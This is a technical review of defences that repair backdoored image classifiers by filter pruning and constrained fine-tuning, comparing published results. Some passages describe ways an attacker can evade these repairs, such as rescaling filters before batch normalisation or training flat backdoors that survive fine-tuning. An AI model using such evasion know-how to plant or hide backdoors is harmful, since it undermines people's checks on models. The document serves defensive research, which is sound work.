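Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, use the size of the weights directly. They measure how much the clean task depends on a filter by its clean loss change, which is the rise in clean loss when the filter is set to zero. The backdoor loss change is the same measure for triggered images and their target label, so only someone who knows the trigger can calculate it.

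In a model trained with weight decay, a filter's norm should roughly reflect its usefulness, because weight decay shrinks weights that don't help fit the training data. But poisoned examples also preserve weights that the clean task doesn't need, so a filter can have a large norm while contributing little to clean accuracy. For example, if the weights that serve the clean task have a norm of 3 and those that serve the trigger have a norm of 4, the whole filter has a norm of 5 but is only as useful on clean images as a filter of norm 3.

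Li and colleagues plotted filter norms and clean loss changes for ResNet-18 models with six different backdoors. Most backdoor filters had larger norms than clean filters with the same clean loss change. A defender should therefore look for filters whose norms are large relative to their clean loss change, not just the largest filters.

To find them, Li and colleagues choose masks between 0 and 1 that minimise

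clean loss + λ · Σ (norm of the filter × its mask)

The penalty lowers a filter's mask in proportion to the filter's norm, and the clean loss counteracts this in proportion to the filter's usefulness.

### An example with four filters

Suppose that removing a filter raises the clean loss by r, and that lowering its mask to m raises it by r(1 − m)². For a filter of norm n, the total loss is then smallest at

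m = 1 − λn / (2r)

or at 0 if this is negative. The table gives the masks for four invented filters.

| Filter | Norm | Rise in clean loss if removed | Mask at λ = 0.01 | Mask at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and useful | 4 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Large and useless | 4 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Small and useful | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Small and useless | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |

With the weaker penalty and a threshold of 0.2, the defender removes only the large, useless filter. A patch detector with unusually large weights would be this kind of filter. The stronger penalty also removes the small, useless filter and still leaves both useful filters almost intact.

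If the backdoor is in the small, useless filter, the weaker penalty leaves it at half strength. The stronger penalty removes it, but in a real network it would also lower the masks of many harmless redundant filters. A defender who removes a fixed number of the filters with low masks could easily miss the backdoor.

The penalty also uses raw norms, so an attacker can evade it by rescaling a filter that comes before batch normalisation. If the attacker cut the norm of the large, useless filter from 4 to 0.4, its mask at λ = 0.01 would be 0.8 instead of 0, and the filter would stay in the model. Using the norms of the combined weights would prevent this.

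### Backdoors in small filters

Li and colleagues found that the weight penalty alone was enough against BadNets and WaNet, but did not fully remove backdoors from attacks such as DFST and LIRA. DFST trains the model to rely on complex internal features instead of a simple pattern, and LIRA learns a nearly invisible trigger together with the classifier. Both can produce backdoor filters whose small norms make them hard to distinguish from redundant filters.

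They added a step called clean suppression, which they apply to a copy of the model before optimising the masks. It changes the weights to maximise

clean loss − μ · Σ w²

The copy unlearns the clean task while weight decay shrinks it. Weights that serve the clean task shrink fastest, because shrinking them both helps the unlearning and reduces the weight penalty. This leaves the backdoor filters larger relative to the rest. The defender then optimises the masks on this copy to restore its clean accuracy. Unlike a redundant filter, a backdoor filter that now pushes clean images towards the target class probably interferes with this, so its mask falls even if its norm is small.

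Suppression can also make useful filters look suspicious. To protect them, Li and colleagues return to the original model and find a further set of masks, between 1 and 2, that minimise

clean loss − λ · Σ (norm of the filter × its mask)

They call this clean preserving and report that the masks of important clean filters rise, while those of backdoor and redundant filters hardly change. The formula doesn't fully explain this result. Its last term favours raising every mask, especially those of large filters, and the clean loss does little to stop the mask of a large trigger-detecting filter from rising if the filter is inactive on clean images. The separation must therefore come mainly from the clean loss, so λ must be small.

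For each filter, the defender adds the mask from the suppressed copy to the mask from clean preserving. The sums range from 1 to 3, and the defender removes the filters with the lowest sums. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues set the cutoff to remove 30 filters from every model.

### Detecting a backdoor with the same measurements

The relation between a filter's norm and its usefulness can also help decide whether a model needs repair. Li and colleagues calculate the rank correlation between the filters' norms and their clean loss changes, first in the received model and then in the suppressed copy. They classify the model as backdoored if the second correlation is at most 0.2 times the first. For example, a fall from 0.60 to 0.09 gives a ratio of 0.15, which is below the threshold.

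The rule assumes that suppression shrinks the filters of a clean model at similar rates, which roughly preserves their order. In a backdoored model, the clean filters shrink while the backdoor filters stay large, so the order changes more. Li and colleagues use each filter's weights and gradient to estimate how much its removal would change the loss on clean data, which avoids removing thousands of filters one at a time. They also rescale both measures within each layer.

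Li and colleagues report that the rule detected 98% of backdoored models across six attacks. The lowest rate, 92.5%, was for an attack that changes its trigger from image to image. The six attacks did not include DFST or LIRA, and Li and colleagues do not report how often the rule flags a clean model.

### Published results

The table gives the results that each method's developers reported at the time for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over their attacks.

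| Method | Clean images | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neuron pruning (2021), six attacks | 5,000 | 97.6% | 1.9% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| | 500 | 97.6% | 1.2% | 94.0% | 92.5% |
| | 50 | 97.6% | 2.1% | 94.0% | 87.5% |
| Adversarial weight masking (2022), five attacks | 5,000 | 99.5% | 11.4% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
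| | 500 | 99.5% | 10.6% | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| | 50 | 99.5% | 12.0% | 88.2% | 78.9% |
| | 10 | 99.5% | 9.8% | 88.2% | 75.1% |
| Magnitude-based neuron pruning (2024), ten attacks | 500 | 99.4% | 4.0% | 92.9% | 92.2% |

The attack success rates for adversarial weight masking are not comparable with the others because Chai and Chen included images that already belonged to the target class. Even a clean model would score about 10% on their test, so they counted the defence as successful if the rate fell below 15%. By that standard, their method worked against all five attacks with ten images. In the same test, adversarial neuron pruning worked against one of the five, and its average clean accuracy was only 62%.

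Having fewer clean images mainly reduces clean accuracy. Adversarial neuron pruning lost half a percentage point with 5,000 images and more than six with 50. Its figures for the patch attack with 50 and 500 images are identical, including the reported spread, so one of them may be a copying error.

Magnitude-based neuron pruning worked less well against some attacks than its average suggests. Even with clean suppression, DFST succeeded 20.4% of the time and LIRA 9.7%. When Li and colleagues ran adversarial neuron pruning on the same ten attacks, DFST succeeded 20% of the time, LIRA 21%, and an attack based on the model's internal features 77%. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-34 and six attacks, magnitude-based pruning lowered average attack success from 96.7% to 4.5% and clean accuracy from 89.6% to 88.7%.

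The method also works less well when the attacker has poisoned few images. The main experiments poisoned 10% of the images. When a patch backdoor was planted with 1%, the repair cut attack success to 3.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.5% to 88.3%. With 0.5%, or 250 images, attack success after the repair was 10.4% and clean accuracy fell to 85.8%. Li and colleagues believe that backdoor weights blend in with clean ones when there is little poison.

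### Filters that serve both tasks

Pruning is simplest when some filters serve only the backdoor. But Li and colleagues also found filters, which they call hybrid filters, whose removal raised both the clean loss and the backdoor loss. The large, useful filter in the four-filter example could be one of these. Its mask would be 0.96, which would leave the backdoor almost intact, and removing the filter would raise the clean loss by 0.5.

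A filter-level mask scales everything a filter contributes by the same factor, so it can't suppress the filter's backdoor behaviour while preserving its use on clean images. If a filter adds 2 to the correct class's score on clean images and 6 to the target class's score on triggered ones, reducing the mask from 1 to a third leaves about 0.7 and 2. Separate masks for each weight can do better if different weights serve the two tasks, but the defender still has to identify which weights serve the backdoor without seeing the trigger.

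Li and colleagues remove backdoor filters that the clean task doesn't need before they remove hybrid filters, which serve both the backdoor and the clean task. Clean preserving produces this order by raising the masks of important hybrid filters. The backdoor may still work through the hybrid filters that remain.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) gives each filter a selection value as well as a mask. A selection value near 1 marks a filter as shared by the clean task and the backdoor task, and exempts it from pruning. Among the other filters, the mask removes those that seem to serve the backdoor. An inverse mask removes those that seem to serve the clean task, which should leave a model that keeps the backdoor but can no longer do the clean task.

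The defender uses this inverse model to create stand-ins for triggered images. They look for changes to clean images that make the full model and the inverse model give the same wrong answer. Such changes probably work through the backdoor. The defender then adjusts the masks and selection values until the repaired model classifies the changed images correctly.

In 288 test cases on image classifiers, with ten clean images per class, the method left a median attack success rate of 4.7%, compared with 25.2% for adversarial neuron pruning and 74.7% for adversarial weight masking. Its median accuracy reduction was 9.8%, while the other two methods caused almost none. It was also less effective against some attacks that alter the whole image.

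### Shrinking or removing

Keeping soft masks requires no threshold and preserves filters that are partly useful, but a weakened trigger detector may still be strong enough for the attack to work. For example, if a trigger adds 10 to the target score and needs only 4 to change the answer, a mask of 0.5 leaves 5, so the attack still succeeds. Removing the filter eliminates its whole contribution, including anything it did for clean images.

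It makes sense to remove filters whose masks are close to zero and check the rest individually. If a half-masked filter contributes almost nothing to accuracy on the clean set, there is little reason to keep it. If removing it clearly lowers accuracy, a soft mask or separate masks for its weights may be a better compromise.

Later retraining can undo a soft mask, because batch normalisation recalculates its statistics and cancels the change to the preceding weights. Masking batch normalisation's scale and shift parameters, γ and β, avoids this, although further training could still change γ.

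### Choosing the threshold

The defender can set a cutoff for the mask values, remove a fixed share or number of filters, or keep removing filters until clean accuracy falls by a chosen amount.

For adversarial neuron pruning, Wu and Wang found that a fixed cutoff on mask values transferred between networks better than pruning a fixed share of filters. Any cutoff from 0.2 to 0.5 removed the patch backdoor and kept accuracy high on ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2. With a fixed share, the defender had to prune 5% of the filters in ResNet-18 to stop the backdoor, but pruning more than 5% in MobileNet-V2 greatly reduced accuracy. MobileNet-V2 also needed a smaller disturbance budget, 0.2 instead of 0.4, for the optimisation to work.

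Removing a fixed number of filters, such as Li and colleagues' 30, is harder to justify. A clean model loses 30 filters too, and a backdoor spread over 100 filters would keep most of them. Wu and Wang's method removed 233 filters to stop the blended attack on the same kind of network.

Settings may not carry over to other kinds of model either. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applied adversarial neuron pruning to an adapter in a model that processes images and text. It used 500 clean samples, about as many as Wu and Wang, but a different disturbance budget (0.012) and mask cutoff (0.5).

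Published results can depend on information that a defender doesn't have. Xu and colleagues found that BackdoorBench chooses the cutoff for adversarial neuron pruning using attack success on the test set. With a rule that didn't use attack success, clean twins lost 6.44 percentage points of accuracy, up from 2.49.

An accuracy limit requires only measurements the defender can make. The defender sets aside part of the clean set, removes filters in order of their mask values, and stops when accuracy on the held-out images has fallen by a chosen amount, such as two percentage points. With 100 held-out images, that is only two more errors, so a small clean set gives a very rough stopping point. The rule also removes filters from a clean model until its accuracy falls. The Fine-Pruning results showed that it can also stop before the backdoor is gone.

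To tune the settings, Wu and Wang suggest planting a patch backdoor in a model with the same architecture, finding values that remove it and using them on the received model. In their tests, the same values of α worked for patch, blended and clean-label attacks. The defender needs enough data to train a comparable model, and the method may give false confidence against a very different backdoor.

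### Signs of failure

A sharp fall in clean accuracy is easy to see and usually means that the defender has removed filters the clean task needs, either because the backdoor uses them too or because the clean set is too small to reveal their importance. Stopping the optimisation early can have the same effect. After 20 steps of adversarial neuron pruning, removing the 4% of filters with the lowest mask values reduced attack success to 6.3%, but clean accuracy fell to 86.7%. Results after 100 steps were close to those after 2,000.

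A surviving backdoor is much harder to notice. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests, adversarial neuron pruning typically left accuracy unchanged while the model still assigned the target label to a quarter of the triggered images. A defender who sees no loss of accuracy should therefore check how far the masks have moved. If none has come near zero, the repair has probably changed very little.

If most of the disturbed model's wrong answers fall in one class, that class may be the attacker's target. This isn't proof, because Wu and Wang's clean model also favoured one class when they disturbed it. An even spread of wrong answers doesn't rule out a backdoor either. Chai and Chen saw an even spread in a backdoored model when they had only ten clean images, and the pruning that followed left the backdoor partly working.

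## Repairing a received model by constrained fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on the clean set, unlike applying a filter-level mask, changes each weight separately, so it can weaken a filter's response to the trigger while preserving its response to clean images. However, unconstrained fine-tuning often leaves the backdoor working.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning often fails

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned a backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images for 100 passes. The attacker had blended a faint picture into 10% of the original training images. Fine-tuning reduced attack success only from 97.7% to 82.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.4% to 92.5%. The norms of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer hardly changed.

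Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images barely changes a trained model's weights because the gradients are too small. The gradient on a weight is roughly the model's remaining error on an image, times the filter's effect on the answer, times the weight's input. A trained model has little error left on clean images. If it gives the true class a probability of 99.9%, the error is 0.001. With 2,500 images in batches of 256, 100 passes take about 1,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, with an input and an effect of 1, plain gradient descent moves the weight by at most 0.01 in total. If a trigger detector is dormant on clean images, its weights don't move at all. Zhu and colleagues measured the gradients on one batch and found them very small everywhere, and no larger for the filters that responded most to the trigger.

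Fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor even when plenty of clean data is available. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) fine-tuned four backdoored models on all the clean training images, then tested the models along a straight line from the received weights through the fine-tuned ones. At the fine-tuned point, most of the backdoors still worked, and only the patch backdoor had clearly weakened. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough, since further along the same line attack success fell sharply and the loss on clean images hardly rose.

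Ordinary fine-tuning works in some cases. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it cut the success rate of a patch backdoor from 93.8% to 1.7% and that of a warping backdoor from 98.9% to 1.3%. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023) reports much broader success. Fine-tuning the whole network on 500 clean images removed most of the 13 backdoors tested on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell by six percentage points on average.

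The two studies' results differ most clearly on the blended attack. Both studies used a PreAct-ResNet18, 500 clean images, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 passes.

| Study | Attack success after fine-tuning | Fall in clean accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 88.0% | 1.4 |
| Karim and colleagues | 4.8% | 6.5 |

Some other training setting must have made the second model change much more. It lost the backdoor and a good deal of accuracy, so ordinary fine-tuning fails partly because it changes the model too little. The constrained methods try to change the model enough to remove the backdoor while losing less accuracy.

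### A plain penalty on weight size

The simplest constraint is stronger weight decay, which shrinks even a dormant trigger detector. Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding γ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which corresponds to λ = 2γ in the usual update rule. The table averages their results for six attacks on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 clean images. The second column estimates how much of a weight would remain if the clean images gave it no gradient and the learning rate stayed at 0.01. The estimate includes momentum, which makes the effect of a constant gradient about ten times as large in their settings.

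| γ | Unsupported weight remaining | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99% | 92.2% | 61.5% |
| 0.001 | 82% | 92.5% | 44.2% |
| 0.005 | 37% | 91.7% | 12.2% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 89.9% | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | almost none | 39.3% | 6.2% |

The penalty weakens the backdoors, and moderate values of γ reduce accuracy only slightly. But the right value depends on the attack, which the defender doesn't know. At γ = 0.005, the blended backdoor still succeeded 7.7% of the time, and a backdoor with a smooth, low-frequency trigger succeeded 33.1% of the time. Doubling γ reduced these rates to 1.2% and 13.6% but lowered the blended model's accuracy by another 2.7 points.

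### FT-SAM

FT-SAM, the method that Zhu and colleagues developed, adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Let w be the weights, L the loss on a batch of clean images, η the learning rate and ρ the size of the neighbourhood. Each update takes two steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss and perturb every weight in the direction that raises the loss: εᵢ = ρ · wᵢ² · gᵢ / √(Σ (wⱼ · gⱼ)²).
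2. Compute the gradient again at the perturbed weights, and apply it to the original ones: w ← w − η · ∇L(w + ε).

The factor wᵢ² directs most of the perturbation to large weights. Suppose one weight is 2 and another is 0.2, both have a gradient of 0.1, and ρ = 0.5. The large weight moves by about 1.0, or 50% of its value, and the small one by 0.01, or 5%. In a real network, ρ limits the perturbation of all the weights together, so ρ = 2 would change each weight by only 0.06% if the perturbation were spread evenly over 11 million weights.

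The perturbation can activate a dormant trigger detector on clean images, as in adversarial neuron pruning. This raises the loss, and the second gradient then reduces the detector's weights, which get no gradient in ordinary fine-tuning. Here the activation must come from changes to earlier filters, because a detector whose gradient is exactly zero is not itself perturbed.

To a first approximation, the loss at the perturbed weights is

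L(w) + ρ · √(Σ (wᵢ · gᵢ)²)

so FT-SAM penalises weights that are both large and influential. Training can lower the second term by shrinking such weights or by making the loss less sensitive to them. The update treats ε as fixed, so unlike weight decay it doesn't pull weights directly towards zero. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless observed that filter norms fell overall, and that the largest filters changed most.

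### Results for FT-SAM

The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on each of the other datasets. Most attacks poison 10% of the training images, and the clean set is 5%. VGG-19 is an older 19-layer classifier.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy: received | Fine-tuned | FT-SAM | Attack success: received | Fine-tuned | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 91.2% | 91.8% | 92.1% | 95.7% | 38.8% | 2.5% |
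| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 87.9% | 89.6% | 89.2% | 87.4% | 16.4% | 2.8% |
| German road signs, PreAct-ResNet18 | 97.4% | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 62.4% | 0.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 56.4% | 55.8% | 52.2% | 89.6% | 41.8% | 1.2% |

The apparent gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from two attacks that left the labels correct. The models poisoned by those attacks started at about 84.5% accuracy and gained more than six percentage points. For the other eight attacks, accuracy fell by 0.5 points on average. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, more than the "slight drop" that Zhu and colleagues describe.

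Using a smaller clean set also lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy after FT-SAM was 92.5% with 5,000 clean images, 92.1% with 2,500 and 90.4% with 500, while average attack success stayed between 2.2% and 2.5%. The method also worked when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training images, leaving an average attack success rate of 3.2%. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning at that rate is unreliable, though, because the ordinary fine-tuning results are identical to those at 5% for every attack, which looks like a copying error.

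### How much the large norms matter

The perturbation is scaled because of a reported link between norms and backdoors. Zhu and colleagues plotted the norm of each filter against its trigger-activated change for ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and found a strong relationship. Tajalli and colleagues found almost no relationship between channel bounds and trigger-activated change, but they compared whole models, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared filters within a model.

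In an experiment without the scaling, average attack success rose from 2.5% to 4.2% and clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 91.0%. The scaling helped especially against one attack, which succeeded 14.0% of the time without it. But most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning comes from perturbing the weights at all, which would help even if backdoor filters were no larger than others.

An attacker can also interfere with the repair by rescaling a filter that comes before batch normalisation. If the attacker multiplies the filter's weights by 10, the perturbation stays the same share of each weight, but the gradient becomes ten times smaller. Each fine-tuning update is therefore a hundred times smaller relative to the weights. A defender can prevent this by rescaling all such filters to a common norm before fine-tuning.

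A defender can apply FT-SAM after a masking method such as adversarial neuron pruning. Ordinary fine-tuning after this pruning sometimes strengthened what was left of a backdoor. For the low-frequency trigger, it raised attack success from 26.4% to 63.3%, whereas FT-SAM on the same pruned model reduced it to 4.0%. But pruning first can also make FT-SAM less effective. When Zhu and colleagues removed filters that were inactive on clean images and then used FT-SAM, one clean-label attack still succeeded 33.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% after FT-SAM alone.

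### Natural gradient fine-tuning

Karim and colleagues change only the final layer and penalise movement away from its received weights. The loss is

L(w) + (η/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)²

where w̄ᵢ is the received weight and η is now the strength of the penalty, which they set to 0.1. Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct class on the clean images, and measures how much the model's clean answers depend on the weight. If Fᵢ is 1, moving the weight by 0.5 adds 0.0125 to the loss. If it is 0.0001, the same move adds almost nothing. Fᵢ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, a table that also records how pairs of weights act together.

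The update multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the full matrix, which is recalculated during training. This gives the natural gradient, whose steps are larger in directions where changing the weights has less effect on the model's answers to clean inputs. On CIFAR-10 the final layer has 5,120 weights, so the matrix has about 26 million entries. A matrix estimated from the gradients of 500 images can't be inverted, so in practice a defender has to add a small constant to its diagonal.

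Most of the improvement came from the choice of optimiser. Ordinary fine-tuning of the final layer left a patch backdoor's success rate at 98.3%, and 2,500 passes reduced it only to 82.3%. The natural gradient reduced it to 1.9% in 100 passes. Karim and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss. The maximum curvature of the clean loss, which measures how sharply it rises around the current weights, was 574 in the received model, 556 after ordinary fine-tuning of the final layer and 2.8 after their method.

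| Dataset | Clean set | Attack success removed by whole-network fine-tuning (points) | Accuracy lost | Attack success removed by natural gradient (points) | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 92.6 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 3.3 |
| German road signs | 3% | 96.5 | 6.1 | 97.4 | 2.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5% | 94.6 | 7.6 | 96.4 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet | 3% | 93.3 | 4.8 | 93.9 | 3.9 |

The main gain is in accuracy, since whole-network fine-tuning already removed most of the backdoors in this study. One backdoor, triggered by a combination of ordinary features, still succeeded 24.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet average is slightly uncertain because two attacks have identical results for every method.

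The penalty had only a small effect. Removing it lowered average clean accuracy over seven attacks from 87.6% to 86.9% and left attack success about the same. The method also worked with only 50 images, reducing attack success for the patch backdoor to 6.9%, though clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 86.8%. On CIFAR-10, a repair took 38 seconds, compared with 78 seconds for fine-tuning the whole network.

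Changing only the final layer disconnects trigger detectors in the earlier layers from the attacker's chosen output but leaves the detectors intact. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored model on Swedish road signs, such detectors kept the backdoor partly working. A repair that also changes the earlier layers is therefore better for a defender who plans to adapt the model to another task.

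### Distance-driven detoxification

Wei and colleagues do the opposite of penalising movement. Their method, D3, rewards distance from the received weights as long as the loss on clean images stays low. It minimises

−d(w, w₀) + λ · max(0, L(w) − ε)

where w₀ denotes the received weights and d is the distance from them, measured only in the fully connected layers. The threshold ε is the clean loss that the defender will accept. At the recommended value of 0.1, the model typically gives the correct class a probability of about 90%. The penalty λ, set to 10, applies only when the loss exceeds the threshold.

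D3 fixes the norm of the selected weights, so it can move them away from their old values only by rotating them. Without this constraint, multiplying all the weights by a constant could increase the distance without necessarily changing any answer. If the norm is R, the distance between the old and new weights depends only on the angle between them. It is R at 60 degrees, 1.41R at 90 degrees and at most 2R, when every weight has changed sign.

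Wei and colleagues justify this by treating the received model as a minimum of the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label. Near a minimum, that loss grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move, but only in directions where it curves upwards. In a flat direction, the weights can move a long way without weakening the backdoor.

The table compares attack success on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 clean images.

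| Attack | Received | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Blended image | 99.9% | 96.1% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Warping | 89.7% | 17.1% | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| Low-frequency trigger | 99.3% | 78.4% | 6.9% | 1.3% |
| Trigger that varies by image | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.06% |

Across these five attacks, clean accuracy averaged 92.3% for D3 and 92.8% for FT-SAM. Shaokui Wei co-wrote both studies, so the comparison is not an independent test of either method.

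The main risk is choosing a poor value of λ. Raising it from 10 to 40 improved average accuracy over three attacks only from 92.1% to 92.5%, but increased the blended attack's success from 0.2% to 23.4%. A defender who tuned λ for clean accuracy would therefore choose the value that gives the worse repair. Raising ε from 0 to 0.5 lowered average attack success from 0.8% to 0.2% and reduced accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, so setting the threshold too loose is safer than setting it too tight.

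D3 also worked with 2,500 images from a generative model instead of real clean ones. The patch backdoor then succeeded 1.1% of the time and the blended backdoor 0.2%. This is useful for a defender who knows the task but has no trusted training images.

### Resetting the weights that change most

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes and Backdoor Activeness*, reset suspect weights before fine-tuning. Their two-stage defence, TSBD, has four steps:

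1. Train a copy of the model to raise the loss on the clean set, until its clean accuracy is about 10%.
2. For each filter, add up the absolute changes in its weights: Σ |wᵢ(copy) − wᵢ(received)|.
3. Return to the received model. In the n% of filters that changed most, set to zero the m% of weights that changed most.
4. Fine-tune this model on the clean set with the loss L(w) + λ · ‖∇L(w)‖, which penalises large gradients.

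For example, with n = 10 and m = 50 in a layer of 512 filters, the defender resets half the weights in 51 filters.

Training a model to forget the clean task can reveal its backdoor. Lin and colleagues explain that an easy way to raise the loss on clean images is to strengthen the filters that respond to the trigger until they override the clean evidence. In PreAct-ResNet18 models with four backdoors, the filters that changed most when one copy was trained to forget the clean task also tended to change most when another copy was trained to forget the backdoor. But forgetting the clean task also changes filters needed for that task. Resetting only some of each filter's weights limits the damage to clean performance, and fine-tuning repairs part of what remains.

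The gradient penalty is meant to stop fine-tuning from bringing the backdoor back. Gradients were larger in the backdoored models than in a clean one, which led to the idea of suppressing them. To avoid costly second derivatives, TSBD approximates the penalised gradient as

(1 − α) · ∇L(w) + α · ∇L(w + r · g/‖g‖)

where g is the current gradient, r a small distance and α = λ/r. When α = 1, this is the FT-SAM update without the scaling by weight size. TSBD therefore combines a milder form of the same idea with a direct reset, and like FT-SAM it needs two gradients per step. Lin and colleagues designed it for a clean set of 5% and tested it against eight attacks.

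*Defense against Backdoor Attacks via Identifying and Purifying Bad Neurons* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes WIPER, which instead penalises weights in filters that contribute little to the clean task, focusing on the last fully connected layers. The penalty is |w| up to a size of 1 and e^(|w| − 1) beyond it, so it rises steeply for very large weights. (The printed formula has a minus sign for weights below −1, which is probably a misprint because it would reward those weights for growing in magnitude.) Most trained image classifiers have weights far smaller than 1, so the exponential part never applies and the penalty pulls equally hard on every suspect weight, whatever its size.

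### Leaving through a permuted copy

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer repair that goes further than D3 by leaving the region around the received weights altogether. The repair relies on the order of the filters in a layer being arbitrary. Swapping two filters, along with the matching inputs of the next layer, changes the model's weights but not its outputs.

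Their method, called two-stage symmetry connectivity, first reorders the filters of a copy so that its internal responses differ as much as possible from the original's. It then trains a curve between the two sets of weights on clean data:

w(t) = (1 − t)² · A + 2t(1 − t) · C + t² · B

A is the received model, B is the reordered copy, and C is the set of weights that training adjusts. At t = 0.5, the model is a quarter A, a quarter B and half C. Models near the middle of the curve perform reasonably well on clean images, because the curve was trained for that, but have a high loss on triggered images. In the second stage, the defender lines up the filters of the received model with those of the chosen model and trains another curve between the two models to recover clean accuracy.

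Peng and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, German road signs and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and reported results comparable to the best existing defences. The method uses the model's original training procedure, so it also works for image encoders that learn without labels. Defences built on a classification loss would need changes to work on these encoders.

The reordered copy also shows a weakness in using distance from the received weights as a goal, because it can be very far from them and still contain exactly the same backdoor. Fine-tuning is unlikely to reorder a whole layer by accident, but a large distance does not prove that the model has been repaired.

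### Pulling back or pushing away

Natural gradient fine-tuning pulls weights towards their received values, on the assumption that the clean set identifies the weights the ordinary task needs and that the trigger doesn't use those weights. The second assumption fails when filters serve both tasks. D3 instead pushes weights away from their received values. It assumes that the backdoor depends on staying near those values, and that a low loss on a small clean set will protect accuracy on other images. That protection weakens as the clean set shrinks, and Wei and colleagues found that accuracy declined. They limit the distance term to a few layers partly to prevent overfitting.

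Natural gradient fine-tuning and D3 conflict less than they appear to, because both try to change the parts of the model that the clean task doesn't use, which ordinary fine-tuning changes too little. A penalty that held every weight equally close to its received value would preserve the backdoor. The penalty in natural gradient fine-tuning is instead weak on weights that clean answers don't depend on, and the optimiser takes its largest steps on those weights. D3 needs its limit on the clean loss for the same reason that natural gradient fine-tuning needs its penalty, to preserve performance on the clean task.

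Fine-tuning that pushes the weights away from their received values has worked better in tests against an attacker who expects fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues trained backdoored models with sharpness-aware minimisation, so that small changes to the weights would not disturb the backdoor. The table gives attack success after each repair for the flattest models they tested.

| Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM | D3 |
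|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 71.2% | 54.8% | 1.2% |
| Blended image | 82.2% | 91.9% | 2.7% |
| Warping | 21.4% | 18.9% | 1.5% |

FT-SAM moves the weights toward a flat region, so it is unlikely to move them out of one that the attacker has already flattened. The experiment did not include natural gradient fine-tuning, which also moves the weights toward a flat region and might have the same problem. The attacker also did not design the backdoor to survive a rotation of the final layer, so the result doesn't show that D3 would withstand an attack aimed at it.

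These results also limit how much can be attributed to large weights. D3 removed backdoors while holding the norm of the selected weights constant, and natural gradient fine-tuning left all the earlier filters at their original size. A defender can weaken a backdoor by shrinking large weights, but also by redirecting or disconnecting them.

### Choosing and checking a repair

The choice of method depends partly on the size of the clean set. With 50 to a few hundred images, natural gradient fine-tuning has the best direct evidence, although at the smallest sizes that evidence covers only a patch backdoor. With 500 images on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM is also an option. It reduced accuracy by about two percentage points in the eight attacks with false labels, while natural gradient fine-tuning reduced it by 3.3 points in a different study. With 2,500 images, FT-SAM and D3 both reduce accuracy only slightly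 on CIFAR-10, and D3 is the better choice if the attacker may have prepared for fine-tuning.

The amount of computation matters mainly for large models. In Karim and colleagues' timings, sharpness-aware fine-tuning of the whole network took about one and a half times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. D3 adds only the distance calculation. TSBD requires an extra round of unlearning, and the method with permuted copies requires training two curves.

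A defender can then proceed as follows:

1. Set aside a fifth of the clean set for testing, and decide how much accuracy to give up.
2. Fine-tune a copy in the ordinary way. Record its accuracy and how far each layer's weights have moved, as a baseline.
3. Run the chosen repair at its published settings. For FT-SAM, these are ρ = 2 for a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 8 for the same network on road signs or Tiny ImageNet, and 6 for VGG-19.
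4. Strengthen the repair until accuracy on the test images reaches the limit. This means raising ρ in FT-SAM, or raising ε or lowering λ in D3.
5. Plant a test trigger in another copy of the received model by training on a mixture of clean and patched images, and repair that copy with the same settings. If the test trigger survives, the repair is too weak.

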